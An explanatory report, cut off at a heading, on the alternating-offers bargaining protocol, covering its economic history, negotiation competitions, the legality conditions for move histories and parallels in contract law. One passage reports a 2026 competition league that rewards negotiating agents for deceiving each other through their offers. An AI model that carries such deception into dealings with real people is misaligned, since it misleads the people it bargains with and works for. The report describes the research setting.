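# The alternating-offers bargaining protocol: time-stamped offers, deadlines and legal histories

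## What alternating-offers bargaining is and how software came to use it

In alternating-offers bargaining, two parties take turns proposing an agreement until one accepts the other's latest proposal or they fail to agree. Suppose the seller of a used car asks $10,000, the buyer offers $5,000, and the seller then asks $9,500. The buyer can accept $9,500, name another price or walk away. If the buyer names $8,000, that price replaces the $9,500 and the seller has the same three choices. Economists developed the procedure in the 1970s and 1980s as a model of how people bargain. Computer scientists then adopted it as a protocol for software agents, which are programs that negotiate on somebody's behalf. A protocol is a set of rules for exchanging messages.

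An offer is a possible agreement, here a price. A proposal is the act of putting an offer to the other party at a given time, and an acceptance is the act of agreeing to the other party's latest offer. In *Multi-Issue Negotiation with Deadlines* (Fatima, Wooldridge and Jennings, 2006), an agent can accept the last offer, make a counteroffer or quit on its turn. There is no separate message for "no" because a counteroffer also serves as a refusal. Economists usually count an offer and the reply to it as one period, but in this report a round is a single move by one agent, either a proposal or an acceptance.

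A state machine with four states can represent the whole procedure. Two states record whose turn it is, and the other two mark the end of the bargaining.

| Current state | After a proposal | After an acceptance | After a walk-away, or when time or turns run out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1's turn | Agent 2's turn | Agreement | No agreement |
| Agent 2's turn | Agent 1's turn | Agreement | No agreement |
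| Agreement | (end) | (end) | (end) |
| No agreement | (end) | (end) | (end) |

The car sale starts in the state "agent 1's turn", with the seller as agent 1, and passes back and forth three times. The table omits the rule that the opening agent cannot accept on its first move, because there is no offer yet to accept. The state shows whose turn it is but not the latest offer, so a program must also store that offer and either count the moves or track the time. The next section gives the exact rules, with a time attached to every move.

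### Prices and bundles

In the car sale, an offer is one number, which the buyer wants lower and the seller wants higher. Many negotiations cover several matters at once. Suppose two friends want to see a film together and must settle on one of 3 films, one of 2 cinemas and one of 6 time slots. An offer is then a bundle with one choice from each list, and there are 3 × 2 × 6 = 36 possible bundles. The protocol is the same, with one friend proposing a bundle and the other accepting it or proposing a different one.

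Bundles let the parties trade. Suppose Ana cares mostly about the film and Ben mostly about the time. The review *The current state of automated negotiation theory* (Vente, Kimmig and colleagues, 2020) describes a common way to put this in numbers, which is to score each choice from 0 to 1, weight each score by the issue's importance, and add up the results. Let Ana's weights be 0.6 for the film, 0.1 for the cinema and 0.3 for the time, and Ben's 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. Each one's favourite film and favourite time score 1 for that person and 0 for the other, and both prefer the same cinema. If they compromise on a film and a time that each scores at 0.5, Ana gets 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.15 = 0.55 and Ben gets 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.6. Both do better if Ana picks the film and Ben picks the time, because Ana then gets 0.7 and Ben 0.8.

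They can find that trade only if they discuss the issues together. Fatima and colleagues compared three procedures: bundling all the issues, settling them separately but at the same time, and settling them one after another. Bundling was best for each party in every setting they analysed, and only bundling guaranteed an outcome that nobody could improve for one party without hurting the other. Bundling may take more computation, since the number of bundles multiplies with each new issue. Adding four choices of where to eat afterwards would turn the friends' 36 possible offers into 144.

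### What an agreement is worth, and when

The scores in the cinema example are utilities. A utility is a number saying how much an agent values an outcome. An agent also needs a number for the outcome in which the talks fail, its reservation value. Suppose a dealer will pay the seller $7,000 for the car at any time, and the buyer thinks the car is worth $11,000. Count the seller's utility as the money received, in thousands of dollars, so that a sale at $9,500 is worth 9.5 and no agreement is worth 7. Count the buyer's utility as 11 minus the price, so that the same sale is worth 1.5 and no agreement is worth 0. Every price between $7,000 and $11,000 then beats failure for both. The buyer's opening $5,000 does not, and the seller would sooner go to the dealer. (Some texts, Vente and colleagues among them, use "reservation value" for the worst offer that an agent still prefers to no agreement,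 rather than for the utility of failing.)

Delay also usually makes an agreement worth less, as when the car loses value or the buyer keeps paying for taxis. The discount factor, written δ, is the share of its value that an agreement keeps when it comes one round later. If δ is 0.9 for the buyer, a purchase at $9,500 is worth 1.5 now, 1.35 a round from now and about 1.2 the round after that. Getting the car for $9,400 one round later is worth 0.9 × 1.6 = 1.44, which is worse than accepting $9,500 now, while getting it for $9,300 is worth 0.9 × 1.7 = 1.53, which is slightly better. The buyer should hold out only with good reason to think that the seller will come down below about $9,333 in the next round.

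Authors apply δ to different units of time, and the choice makes a large difference. Fatima and colleagues discount the value at every step, so with δ = 0.9 an agreement in the tenth period keeps 0.9 to the ninth power, or about 39 percent, of its value. Vente and colleagues measure time from 0 at the start to 1 at the deadline, whatever the number of moves, so the same δ leaves 90 percent of the value at the deadline.

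### Threats that nobody would carry out

Game theorists use the idea of an equilibrium to work out how an agent should play when the other agent is also trying to do well. The simplest case of bargaining is enough to explain the idea. The seller names one price, the buyer accepts or rejects it, and the bargaining ends.

A strategy is a complete plan, which for the seller is a price and for the buyer is a reply to every price the seller might name. Suppose the buyer plans to refuse anything above $8,000. The seller's best response is to ask $8,000, which is more than the dealer's $7,000. At that price, the buyer could not do better with any other plan. The two strategies form a Nash equilibrium because neither agent gains by changing strategy alone.

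In this equilibrium, however, the seller gives in to a threat that is not credible. If the seller asks $10,000 anyway, the buyer's plan is to refuse and go home with nothing, but accepting would bring a gain of 1, so a buyer who cares only about that gain would accept. The same construction supports any price from $7,000 to $11,000, because for each of them the buyer can plan to refuse anything higher. Nash equilibrium is therefore almost no help in predicting the price.

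A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a pair of strategies that remains a Nash equilibrium after every legal history, meaning from every point the negotiation could reach under the rules, including points the two strategies would never lead to. In the one-price game, this means the buyer's reply must be sensible for every price the seller could name. The buyer then accepts anything below $11,000, and the seller, knowing this, asks for $11,000 or a cent less and gets the entire $4,000 gain from the trade. Fatima and colleagues reach the same result for two agents dividing a pie with a deadline of one round, where the proposer takes everything. They acknowledge in a footnote that a responder left with nothing might refuse, so in practice the proposer would have to leave just enough to win acceptance, but they round that amount to zero for simplicity.

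People in laboratory experiments often refuse small shares, even when refusing costs them money. The problem lies more in the assumed utilities than in the argument itself, since a person who dislikes being pushed into a bad deal cares about more than money. The utilities in the model therefore have to describe what the parties care about.

With more than one round, each agent's threat to refuse depends on what it could get by proposing next, and the discount factor begins to matter. Debraj Ray, an economist at New York University, calls the longer game "a beautiful example of the bite created by subgame perfection" in his lecture notes *Binding Agreements I* (2006).

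### From Stockholm to software

*Bargaining and markets* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 1990) traces the formal theory of bargaining to John Nash's work in the early 1950s. Before Nash, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, had left the outcome of bargaining to the psychology of the players. Nash derived the outcome from the players' attitudes to risk and what each would get if they disagreed. His theory had no sequence of offers and counteroffers, so it included no cost of delay.

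Ingolf Ståhl of the Stockholm School of Economics introduced sequential moves in his book *Bargaining Theory* (1972), in which two parties take turns for a limited number of periods. He applied the model to questions such as how many shares one company should pay for another in a merger, or how two companies might divide a market. *Ståhl's bargaining model* (1992) treats games of this kind as bargaining that must end after one week, with neither side getting anything if they have not agreed by then. The last part of this history depends on a method that Fatima and colleagues credit to Ståhl, which is to work out what would happen in the final period and reason backwards to the first. Ståhl's players chose from a fixed number of alternatives, whereas later models let them propose any division.

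Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, removed the final period. His two players divide a pie of size 1 and can refuse each other's offers forever, so backward reasoning has no last step to start from. He found that subgame perfection still gives a single division in the main cases, determined by how much each player loses by waiting. Computer science adopted the turn-taking and the shrinking pie from his model.

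Rubinstein's assumption about what the players know was harder to carry over to software. In his model, each player knows how the other values the pie and how much the other loses from delay. A program buying bandwidth from a stranger's program knows neither. Peyman Faratin, Carles Sierra and Nicholas Jennings started from this problem in *Negotiation Decision Functions for Autonomous Agents* (1998). Their agents still take turns making offers, but each keeps its deadline and preferences private and computes its next offer from what it can observe: the time left, the resources left and how the other side has behaved so far. They wanted a workable strategy and did not claim that it was an equilibrium.

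The two traditions came together again in 2006, when Jennings and two other researchers worked out equilibria for agents with deadlines, discount factors and uncertainty about each other's utilities. These agents have to calculate their offers during the negotiation, whereas agents with complete information can do so before it begins. Uncertainty can also delay agreement beyond the first period.

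### The competition and its platforms

Practical strategies need to be tested against each other, because one that does well against a soft opponent may do badly against a stubborn one. Researchers at Delft University of Technology and Bar-Ilan University built Genius, a Java program in which agents from different authors could negotiate with each other under the same rules. The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) developed around Genius. According to ANAC (2026), the competition has run every year since 2010 and will hold its 18th edition in Kyoto in August 2027.

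The early editions of ANAC added complications one at a time. According to its list of past events, the 2010 competition had two-party negotiation with three minutes per agent. The 2011 edition added a discount factor, 2012 added private reservation values, and 2014 added very large sets of possible offers. In 2015 the competition went beyond two parties, which requires an extended protocol. Vente and colleagues describe one, the Stacked Alternating Offers Protocol, in which each agent in turn may make a new proposal or accept the most recent one.

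The competition now runs on NegMAS, a Python platform, and has kept the two-party protocol. In ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League (ANL) 2025* (2025), one "center" agent held a series of separate negotiations with different opponents. Its score depended on the combination of deals, as it would for a buyer who needs ten paintings in all and must not spend the whole budget on the first supplier. Each negotiation followed the alternating-offers protocol, with a limit of 10 to 1,000 rounds. Some negotiation software counts a round as one move by every agent, so a ten-round limit there allows two agents twenty moves in total.

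The following year's main contest also kept the protocol, and this time the agents knew the number of rounds in advance. ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League (ANL) 2026* (2026) instead changed the aim, rewarding agents for deceiving each other. The first part of an agent's score is its gain over its reservation value, as a fraction of the largest gain it could have made. An agent with a reservation value of 0.2 and a best possible outcome of 1 that settles for 0.6 scores (0.6 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2) = 0.5. The two agents then divide one extra point according to how well each has guessed the other's ranking of the possible agreements. Agents cannot state their preferences under the plain protocol, so they can mislead only through the offers they make and refuse. The rules also forbid agents to store anything between negotiations, so an agent can learn about its opponent only from the moves in the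 current negotiation.

Two other leagues used the same protocol in 2026. In the supply-chain league, agents manage simulated factories and bargain over inputs and sales. ANAC's *The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition at IJCAI 2026* specifies alternating offers for all of these negotiations. The human-agent league added free text. Under ANAC's *Call for Submissions*, an agent may attach a written message to its offer to explain or persuade, and the human may write back, but the available moves are still to accept, counter or end the negotiation. The organisers planned to screen the entries against language models playing people of various personalities, then test the best against human bargainers.

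## Which sequences of moves are legal

The table of states for the car sale records whose turn it is, but it can't settle a dispute over what happened. For example, the buyer might claim to have accepted $9,500 before the seller went back up to $10,000. Settling this takes a list of all the moves, with the offer and time of each, and a test of which lists are permitted. Dave de Jonge's free textbook *Introduction to Automated Negotiation* (2025) gives both. The book is extended every few months. The model described here comes from the August 2026 version, and the November version added only a chapter on large sets of offers.

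### Moves and delays

A move is a record with four parts: the agent that makes it, the word "propose" or "accept", an offer, and a time. If the seller opens one minute after the start, the record is (seller, propose, $10,000, 1). An acceptance has the same form, for example (buyer, accept, $9,500, 8). It repeats the price even though the buyer can accept only one offer at any moment. The last record of a successful negotiation therefore contains the whole deal, and a program can detect when the two sides have different prices in mind.

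Messages take time to travel, and the sender cannot predict how long. The delay, written ε, is the time a message takes to reach the other agent. A negotiation history is the full ordered list of moves and delays so far: a move, its delay, the next move, its delay, and so on. The history

(seller, propose, $10,000, 1), 1, (buyer, propose, $8,000, 3)

means that the seller sent a price at minute 1, the message arrived a minute later, and the buyer replied at minute 3. The time in a record is always the time of sending. Neither agent sees this complete list, because an agent learns of an incoming message only when it arrives.

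### The six conditions

The two agents agree on a time deadline T and a round limit N before they start. No agreement can be made after clock time T, and the agents may make at most N moves in total. A history is legal if it meets six conditions.

1. The agents alternate, so two moves in a row never come from the same agent. Every proposal then gets an answer before the next one goes out, and there is never more than one offer waiting for a reply.
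2. A reply comes after the message it answers has arrived. If a move has time t and delay ε, the next move has a time later than t + ε. An agent could otherwise "answer" an offer it had not yet seen. Since no message arrives before its sender sends it, the condition also makes the times rise along the list.
3. No move has a time later than T. Bagga, Paoletti and Stathis (2022), in *Deep Learnable Strategy Templates for Multi-Issue Bilateral Negotiation*, give two reasons for having a deadline. Without one the agents might go on forever, and an agent with unlimited time could send a huge number of proposals simply to learn what the other side likes.
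4. The history contains at most N moves. The clock alone does not guarantee this. Two programs on one machine can exchange thousands of proposals in a second, and if each reply took half as long as the one before, infinitely many would fit in before the deadline. A round limit also makes the length of the talks independent of how fast the programs and the network happen to be.
5. An acceptance repeats the offer in the move just before it. This is the latest-offer rule, and it ensures that both agents have agreed to the same thing. It also rules out an acceptance as the opening move.
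6. Nothing follows an acceptance. A buyer who could accept $9,500 and then carry on bargaining would hold a guaranteed deal while trying for a better one.

Whether a move is legal does not depend on what an offer is worth to anybody. The buyer may propose $20,000, the seller may answer a generous price by asking for more, and either may repeat the same number ten times, even if these moves are foolish. Anyone who has the list, the two limits and the set of possible offers can therefore check whether a history is legal without knowing what either party wants.

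The conditions also leave open who begins. The parties have to settle that beforehand, and in the car sale it is the seller.

### Four short histories

Let T be 10 minutes and N be 4. The table puts four histories from the car sale to the test.

| History | Moves, with the delay of each message between them | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A | (seller, propose, $10,000, 1), 1, (buyer, propose, $8,000, 3), 1, (seller, propose, $9,500, 5), 1, (buyer, accept, $9,500, 8) | Legal |
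| B | (seller, propose, $9,500, 1), 1, (buyer, propose, $8,000, 3), 1, (seller, propose, $10,000, 5), 1, (buyer, accept, $9,500, 8) | Breaks condition 5 |
| C | (seller, propose, $10,000, 1), 3, (buyer, propose, $8,000, 2) | Breaks condition 2 |
| D | (seller, propose, $10,000, 1), 1, (buyer, propose, $8,000, 3), 1, (buyer, accept, $8,000, 5) | Breaks condition 1 |

History A ends in a sale at $9,500. The seller's second price reaches the buyer at minute 6, and the buyer accepts at minute 8 with the fourth and last move. If the buyer had instead proposed $9,000 then, the history would still have been legal, but the talks would have failed because the seller would have had no move left to accept with.

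History B is the dispute from the start of this section. The seller had asked for $9,500 earlier, but the buyer countered with $8,000 and the seller then asked for $10,000. At minute 8, the buyer can accept only the $10,000 offer.

History C is illegal because the buyer offered $8,000 at minute 2, before its turn. The seller's message took three minutes and arrived at minute 4, and under these rules it was not the buyer's turn until then. The buyer may well have meant the $8,000 as an opening price of its own. A list without delays would not show the problem, because the agents take turns and the times rise.

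History D satisfies the latest-offer rule, since $8,000 is the latest offer, but it is illegal because the buyer moved twice in a row. The protocol has no separate rule against an agent accepting its own proposal, and needs none. An agent that does so immediately breaks the alternation rule, and one that does so after the other agent's counter-proposal breaks the latest-offer rule.

An agent may accept an offer identical to its own if the other agent has just proposed it. Suppose the seller proposes $9,000, the buyer also proposes $9,000 instead of accepting, and the seller accepts. This is legal because the seller is accepting the buyer's proposal. Until then there is no agreement, even though both agents have proposed the same price, because only an acceptance makes a deal.

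### Building the legal histories one move at a time

The six conditions determine whether a finished list of moves is legal. A program in the middle of a negotiation, or a theorist who wants to treat the negotiation as a game, needs to know which moves are legal next. De Jonge's chapter on game theory provides this by building the legal histories recursively, each from a shorter one.

The construction starts from the empty history, in which nobody has moved. This history is legal, and the opening agent moves next. That agent may propose any offer in the agreed set at any time up to T, but it cannot accept because no offer has been made yet.

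A legal history can be extended only if its last move is a proposal. If one agent proposed an offer x at time t and the message takes ε to arrive, the other agent moves next. It may propose any offer in the set, but it may accept only x. Its move must come after t + ε and no later than T. Each such move produces a longer legal history, and legal histories arise in no other way.

A history is terminal when it is legal and no further move can follow. This happens if the last move is an acceptance, if the agents have already made N moves, or if the latest proposal arrives too late for an answer. With T = 10, a proposal that the seller sends at 9.5 and that takes 0.2 minutes to arrive leaves the buyer 0.3 minutes to respond. If the same proposal takes 0.6 minutes, it arrives after the deadline and the history is terminal.

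In History A, the seller could have opened at any time up to minute 10. Its $10,000 offer arrived at minute 2, so the buyer could reply at any time after that and could accept only that price. The buyer's $8,000 offer arrived at minute 4 and the seller's $9,500 offer at minute 6. Each time, the other agent had a new offer it could accept and less time to act.

Negotiation software often provides the agent with a list of its legal moves. *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for language models that negotiate over a price, gives the agent the round number, the rounds remaining, whether an offer is on the table and the decisions now open to it. "Accept" is listed only when there is an offer to accept. The software must also handle rule-breaking, which a formal definition does not cover. If the agent names a price outside the permitted range, the program moves it to the nearest permitted price and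 logs a violation. If the program cannot interpret the agent's answer, it accepts the standing offer for the agent, provided that the offer is at least as good for the agent as walking away. Otherwise it repeats the agent's reservation price, the worst price the agent would still take.

### Why every opening part must be legal

If a legal history is cut short after any of its moves, the remaining history is also legal. The recursive construction guarantees this because it forms each longer history by adding one move to a legal history. The six conditions also imply it. Alternation, reply times and the latest-offer rule each compare a move with the one directly before it, so removing later moves does not affect them. The deadline applies to each move separately, and a shorter history cannot exceed the round limit. An acceptance can only be the last move, so removing it leaves only proposals.

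Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, include this property in their definition of a game in which players move in sequence. The set of histories must contain the empty history, and whenever it contains a sequence of actions, it must also contain that sequence without its last action. They need this because a strategy in such a game assigns an action to every history after which the player has to move. If a four-move history were legal but the sequence of its first three moves were not, the players would reach a point where no strategy specified an action.

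Suppose a rule without this property made a history legal only if it ended in agreement. After the seller opened with $10,000, the history would be illegal until somebody accepted. The seller could not know at minute 1 whether it was breaking the rules, and a referee could not object to any move until the talks were over, when it would be too late to ask for a different one. Under the six conditions, a referee that receives the moves and their delays can judge each one as it comes. If the list was legal up to that point, the referee needs only the previous move, its delay and a count.

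### How many there are

The recursive construction also makes it possible to count the terminal histories. For a first count that ignores times, suppose the same agent always opens, the only offers are A and B, and the agents may make two moves in all. The opening agent proposes A or B, so there are two terminal histories in which the other agent accepts. There are four more in which it makes a counter-proposal, since either offer can follow either opening. The total is six.

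In general, let there be m possible offers. An acceptance that comes after one proposal ends m different histories, an acceptance after two proposals ends m², and so on up to N − 1 proposals, which leave room for exactly one acceptance. The remaining terminal histories consist of N proposals and no acceptance, and there are m^N of them. The total is

m + m² + ... + m^N.

For the two friends and their 36 bundles, a limit of ten moves gives about 3.8 × 10^15 terminal histories. A computer examining a billion of them per second would need about 43 days to get through them all. With the 144 offers that include a place to eat, the count is about a million times larger. With 36 offers and a limit of twenty moves, which is ten rounds in some software, the count is about 1.4 × 10^31.

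These histories have only 37 possible outcomes, since the friends either agree on one of 36 bundles or fail to agree. About 97 percent of the terminal histories are failures, because the last term of the sum is by far the largest. This percentage reflects only the number of ways two agents can exchange ten proposals without either accepting, not how often real negotiations fail.

Leaving time aside, the rules also depend only on the latest offer and the number of moves so far, not on the full history. In the friends' negotiation, this gives 1 + 9 × 36 = 325 situations in which somebody still has a move. An agent may still want the full history, for instance to guess from earlier proposals which film the other person cares about.

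Counting legal sequences soon becomes pointless once times are included. If agents could move only on the minute, from minute 1 to minute 10, and messages arrived instantly, a sequence of four moves could have 210 different timings. If agents can move at any instant, the number of timings is infinite, as is the number of possible offers when a price can take any value in a range.

*MCTS-based Automated Negotiation Agent* (2019) describes an agent that can choose a move when there are infinitely many. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, which evaluates moves by simulating how the rest of the game might go. The usual version tries every available move at least once, which is impossible here, so this agent adds new offers to its search slowly as the number of simulations grows. With about 50,000 simulations per proposal, which took about three minutes, it could consider roughly 200 offers.

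### Refusing, leaving and staying silent

De Jonge's model has no separate moves for rejecting an offer, walking out or failing to answer.

A counter-proposal includes a refusal, as in the car sale. Many texts still list "reject" as a separate move, with different meanings. Bagga and colleagues' agent first decides whether to accept or reject an offer, and if it rejects, a second procedure works out what to propose. Rejection is a step in that agent's reasoning, and the negotiation continues. In *MCTS-based Automated Negotiation Agent*, a rejection is a message that ends the negotiation.

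The number of terminal histories depends on whether an agent refuses with a plain "no" or with a counter-proposal. Osborne and Rubinstein describe a game in which one player proposes a division of two indivisible units and the other says yes or no. With three possible divisions and two answers to each, the game has six terminal histories. De Jonge's model with three offers and two moves has 3 + 9 = 12. The three acceptances are the same, but each of the three refusals now appears in three versions, one for each counter-proposal the second agent can make. The counter-proposal has no effect, because no move is left in which to accept it.

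Combining refusal with a counter-proposal also puts some pressure on the agent that refuses, unlike in the yes-or-no game. Suppose Ana decides halfway through that she would rather stay at home. If she had to move, she would have to propose one of the 36 bundles, and Ben could accept it.

Walking out would solve the problem for her. The state table for the car sale in the previous section allowed this, but De Jonge's model doesn't include it. Aydoğan, Festen and Hindriks (2017) describe two protocols for more than two agents that differ on this point. The Stacked Alternating Offers Protocol lets an agent walk away on its turn. In the other protocol, all the agents make bids and then vote on them, and nobody can walk away.

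Adding withdrawal to the model would be simple. It needs a third kind of record, with an agent and a time but no offer, and a rule that nothing may follow it. If an agent could leave at any turn, including the first, the number of terminal histories would grow by only a fraction 1/m, or about 3 percent for the friends. Whether the omission matters depends on what an agent loses by waiting. If a dealer will pay a seller $7,000 at any time, the seller can let the talks run out and still get that price. If the dealer's price fell by 10 percent each round, leaving at once would bring $7,000, but four more rounds without agreement would reduce that to about $4,600. An agent in several negotiations may also want to end one early so that it can commit itself elsewhere.

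Even without a way to withdraw, Ana can let the talks fail by ignoring Ben's latest proposal until the deadline, since nobody is obliged to move before then. The model does not record this either. If the last entry is Ben's proposal at minute 5, the history is the same whether Ana is thinking or has gone to bed. If she has already sent a reply that Ben has not received, a complete history would contain her move.

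 A history that ends in this way is legal but not terminal, because until minute 10 Ana could still have accepted.

If an agent stays silent until the deadline T, the history has no acceptance or rejection to end it. This is a problem for game-theoretic analysis, which assigns utilities to terminal histories. One remedy is to add a move that means "no answer before T". Another is to count any legal history as terminal once the deadline has passed and give each agent its reservation value. The model also needs a clock as well as the round limit N because, with N alone, an agent that never replied could leave the other waiting forever without either breaking a rule. *MCTS-based Automated Negotiation Agent* has no deadline, so it counts infinite histories as terminal, alongside those that end in acceptance or rejection.

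### The negotiation thread of 1998

A well-known predecessor of De Jonge's model appears in *Negotiation Decision Functions for Autonomous Agents* (1998), where Faratin, Sierra and Jennings define a legal sequence of moves, which they call a "negotiation thread". *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) cites the 1998 paper as the direct inspiration for its own alternating-offers protocol.

A thread is a finite sequence of messages, each with a sender, a receiver and a time, that meets five conditions. The receiver of each message sends the next one. The times never decrease. Only the two agents take part, and neither sends a message to itself. Each message contains either values that its sender finds acceptable or the word "accept" or "reject". A thread is active unless its last message contains "accept" or "reject".

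An earlier paper by Sierra, Faratin and Jennings, *A Service-Oriented Negotiation Model between Autonomous Agents*, gives an example in which a client is willing to pay between £0 and £20 and a server is willing to take between £17 and £35. The client opens with £10, the server answers £25, the client moves to £12 and the server to £23. All four messages meet the condition on values, because each price lies in the range of the agent that sends it. A client's proposal of £21 would break the condition, even though it lies in the server's range. In de Jonge's model, £21 would be as legal as any other offer in the set. Because preferences are private in the 1998 model, an outsider checking the thread could not tell that the client's £21 proposal broke the condition.

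In the 1998 definition, an agent accepts without naming a price, and "accept" refers to the offer it has just received. An agent therefore cannot record the mistake in history B, where the buyer accepted $9,500 after the seller had moved to $10,000. A footnote adds that an offer commits the agent that made it until a counter-offer arrives. The latest-offer rule is thus built into the notation, whereas it must be stated separately for de Jonge's fuller records. However, the 1998 definition is looser in one respect, because its five conditions alone would permit a thread that opened with "accept", or one in which the agents kept making offers after an acceptance. The surrounding text excludes the second possibility by describing an exchange that continues until one side accepts or ends the talks.

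Faratin and colleagues also allow two messages to carry the same time, which de Jonge's second condition forbids. They assume that both agents read the same clock and that messages arrive instantly, so a thread contains no delays. They justify the common clock by arguing that offers were infrequent in their application, a British Telecom process in which programs acting for different departments negotiated over the work needed to prepare a customer's quotation.

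The 1998 model sets no limit on time or rounds except the agents' private deadlines. In the earlier paper, an agent accepts an offer if it is at least as good as the counter-offer the agent was about to send, and otherwise sends the counter-offer. The 1998 paper adds a third response, which is to reject if the agent's own deadline has passed. A limit is needed because, as the earlier paper points out, two agents that merely imitate each other's concessions might otherwise negotiate forever.

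Even with an explicit "reject", a thread can stay active after an agent's deadline has passed. An agent applies the response rule only when it receives an offer. If the client's deadline passes while the server is still considering its next price, the client cannot send "reject", because it is not the client's turn. The thread stays active until the server sends another offer, or forever if it never does.

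## Which offers can still be accepted

In history B, the buyer tried to accept $9,500 after the seller had gone back up to $10,000. The latest-offer rule made that move illegal, but the buyer had already lost the $9,500 offer five minutes earlier by answering it with $8,000, because a counter-proposal closes the offer it answers.

The latest-offer rule makes haggling risky. The $9,500 offer is worth 1.5 to the buyer, and a purchase at $8,000 would be worth 3. If the $9,500 offer stayed open, the buyer could try $8,000 and return to $9,500 after a refusal, losing only a little time. Under the latest-offer rule, the seller may respond to $8,000 by selling to the dealer, and the buyer then gets nothing. If a refusal would always lead to that sale, countering is worthwhile only when the seller is more likely than not to accept $8,000, since half of 3 is 1.5. If the buyer is sure that the seller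 would simply ask $9,500 again, the rule makes almost no difference.

The rule also limits an agent to at most one open offer to the other side at any time. Without it, a seller who had asked $10,000, then $9,500, then $9,200 would have three offers open at once. The buyer could always take the lowest, so the seller could never go back up, even after hearing from a keener customer, and would have a reason to make fewer concessions. Even with the rule, an agent cannot withdraw its open offer, because it has no move to make until the other agent has answered.

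### Counter-offers in contract law

English judges applied the same rule to letters in the nineteenth century. (Lawyers use "offer" for what the protocol calls a proposal.) In *Hyde v Wrench*, decided in December 1840, the owner of a farm had asked £1,200 and the buyer had declined. On 6 June the owner wrote offering to sell for £1,000 and said he would not alter this offer. The buyer's representative called on him and offered £950. The owner asked for time to think and refused on 27 June. Two days later the representative wrote to accept the £1,000 offer. The owner replied only that he would see his solicitor, and the buyer sued to make him sell.

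The buyer's lawyers argued that the owner had never withdrawn his £1,000 offer, so the buyer could still accept it. The owner's lawyers answered that the buyer's £950 offer had ended it and that the buyer could not revive it without the owner's agreement. Lord Langdale, the judge, sided with the owner, holding that by offering £950 the buyer had "rejected the offer previously made by the Defendant" and could not revive it by accepting it later. The owner's promise not to alter his price did not help the buyer. The House of Lords cited the Chancery Division ruling as late as 1979, in *Gibson v Manchester City Council*.

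When the case is written as a history, the seller proposes £1,000, the buyer proposes £950, and the buyer later accepts £1,000, which breaks the latest-offer rule. De Jonge's model cannot represent the seller's refusal because it included no new price.

The Convention on Contracts for the International Sale of Goods, which the United Nations (1980) adopted for sales between businesses in different countries, contains the rule in two articles. Under article 17, an offer ends when a rejection reaches the person who made it, even if that person had promised to keep it open. Under article 19, a reply that claims to accept but changes the terms is a rejection and a counter-offer. Two details differ from the protocol:

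- A person may revoke an offer under article 16 as long as the revocation arrives before the other side has sent an acceptance, unless the offer was irrevocable. In the protocol every offer is irrevocable until the other agent moves.
- A rejection takes effect on arrival. A buyer who posts a refusal and then thinks better of it can therefore still accept by telephone before the letter arrives. In the protocol, the buyer's turn is over once the counter-proposal has gone out.

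Article 19 also allows a reply that changes the terms only slightly to count as an acceptance, changes included, unless the other side objects without undue delay. The article treats changes to price, payment, quality, quantity, delivery, liability or the settlement of disputes as material, so they fall outside this exception. UNCITRAL (2004), the UN's commission on trade law, collected court decisions on which changes are material. German courts ruled that supplying fewer pairs of shoes than ordered was a counter-offer, and so was offering "unwrapped" bacon in answer to an order for bacon. A Hungarian court ruled that a request to keep the contract confidential until a joint announcement was not material. Austria's supreme court went further and held that a change in the other side's favour is not material.

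Software that follows the protocol doesn't have to make that judgement, because an acceptance must repeat the offer exactly. A buyer who is offered a car at $9,500 and wants a set of winter tyres included at that price has to send a new proposal, and can then no longer accept the original offer. This rule is stricter than the law, but a program can check it by comparing two records.

Contract law also lets a party ask about other terms without closing the offer. *Case Brief*, a summary of the later English case *Stevenson, Jacques & Co. v McLean*, describes a seller who had offered goods at 40 shillings a ton for cash. The buyers telegraphed to ask whether he would accept 40 shillings for delivery over two months or, if not, the longest limit he could give. The judge held that this was an inquiry and left the offer open, unlike the £950 offer in *Hyde v Wrench*. In the alternating-offers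 protocol, the buyers could have asked only by proposing the new terms, which would have closed the original offer.

### Proposing an old offer back

An agent can often get around the latest-offer rule by proposing an offer the other side made earlier, which De Jonge calls reproposing. In his example, an agent is about to propose an offer worth 0.5 to itself, although the other side earlier proposed one worth 0.6 to the agent. The agent should propose that earlier offer instead.

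1. Whenever a proposal arrives, compare it with the best offer received so far and store the better of the two.
2. On the agent's own turn, work out the next proposal in the usual way.
3. If the stored offer is worth at least as much to the agent as the planned one, send the stored offer instead.

Suppose an agent plans a series of proposals worth 0.9, 0.8, 0.65 and 0.5 to itself, and the other side's replies to the first three are worth 0.6, 0.3 and 0.4 to it. The agent turns down the 0.6 because it still hopes for 0.8. By its fourth turn it would settle for 0.5, but the only offer it can accept is worth 0.4. If it proposes the deal worth 0.6 that it rejected earlier, it stands to get more than its planned proposal would give it. That deal is also more likely to be accepted, because the other side has already offered it, whereas the planned proposal is a guess about what the other side might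 take.

Reproposing an earlier offer helps mostly with bundles. Ben does not know what Ana values, so he may suggest a film she loves, then one she dislikes, without giving up much himself. With a single price, the seller's demands normally fall, so the latest offer is the buyer's best so far, and reproposing helps only after a reversal like the one in history B.

History B also shows when the method fails. The buyer's reply was the last of the four moves allowed, so the seller could not have accepted a reproposed $9,500. The buyer's only useful move was to accept $10,000, for a gain of 1. With a limit of five moves, the seller could have accepted the $9,500. Too little time before the deadline has the same effect as too few moves.

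Reproposing can also fail because the other side is no longer willing. The seller who went from $9,500 to $10,000 may have had another enquiry in the meantime. Delay alone can also make a party refuse terms it once offered. Suppose Ben's early offer would have been worth 0.5 to him if Ana had accepted it at once, his discount factor is 0.9, and he can get 0.3 at any time by going out with someone else. If Ana proposes the same bundle and he could accept it five rounds after she could have, it is worth 0.5 × 0.9⁵, or about 0.295, so he should refuse. Ben also learns from the reproposal what Ana would now settle for, which may encourage him to hold out for more.

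The buyer's letter of 29 June in *Hyde v Wrench* was in effect a new proposal to buy at £1,000. He believed he was accepting the seller's offer at that price, but his own counter-offer of £950 had already ended it.

### Several offers in one turn

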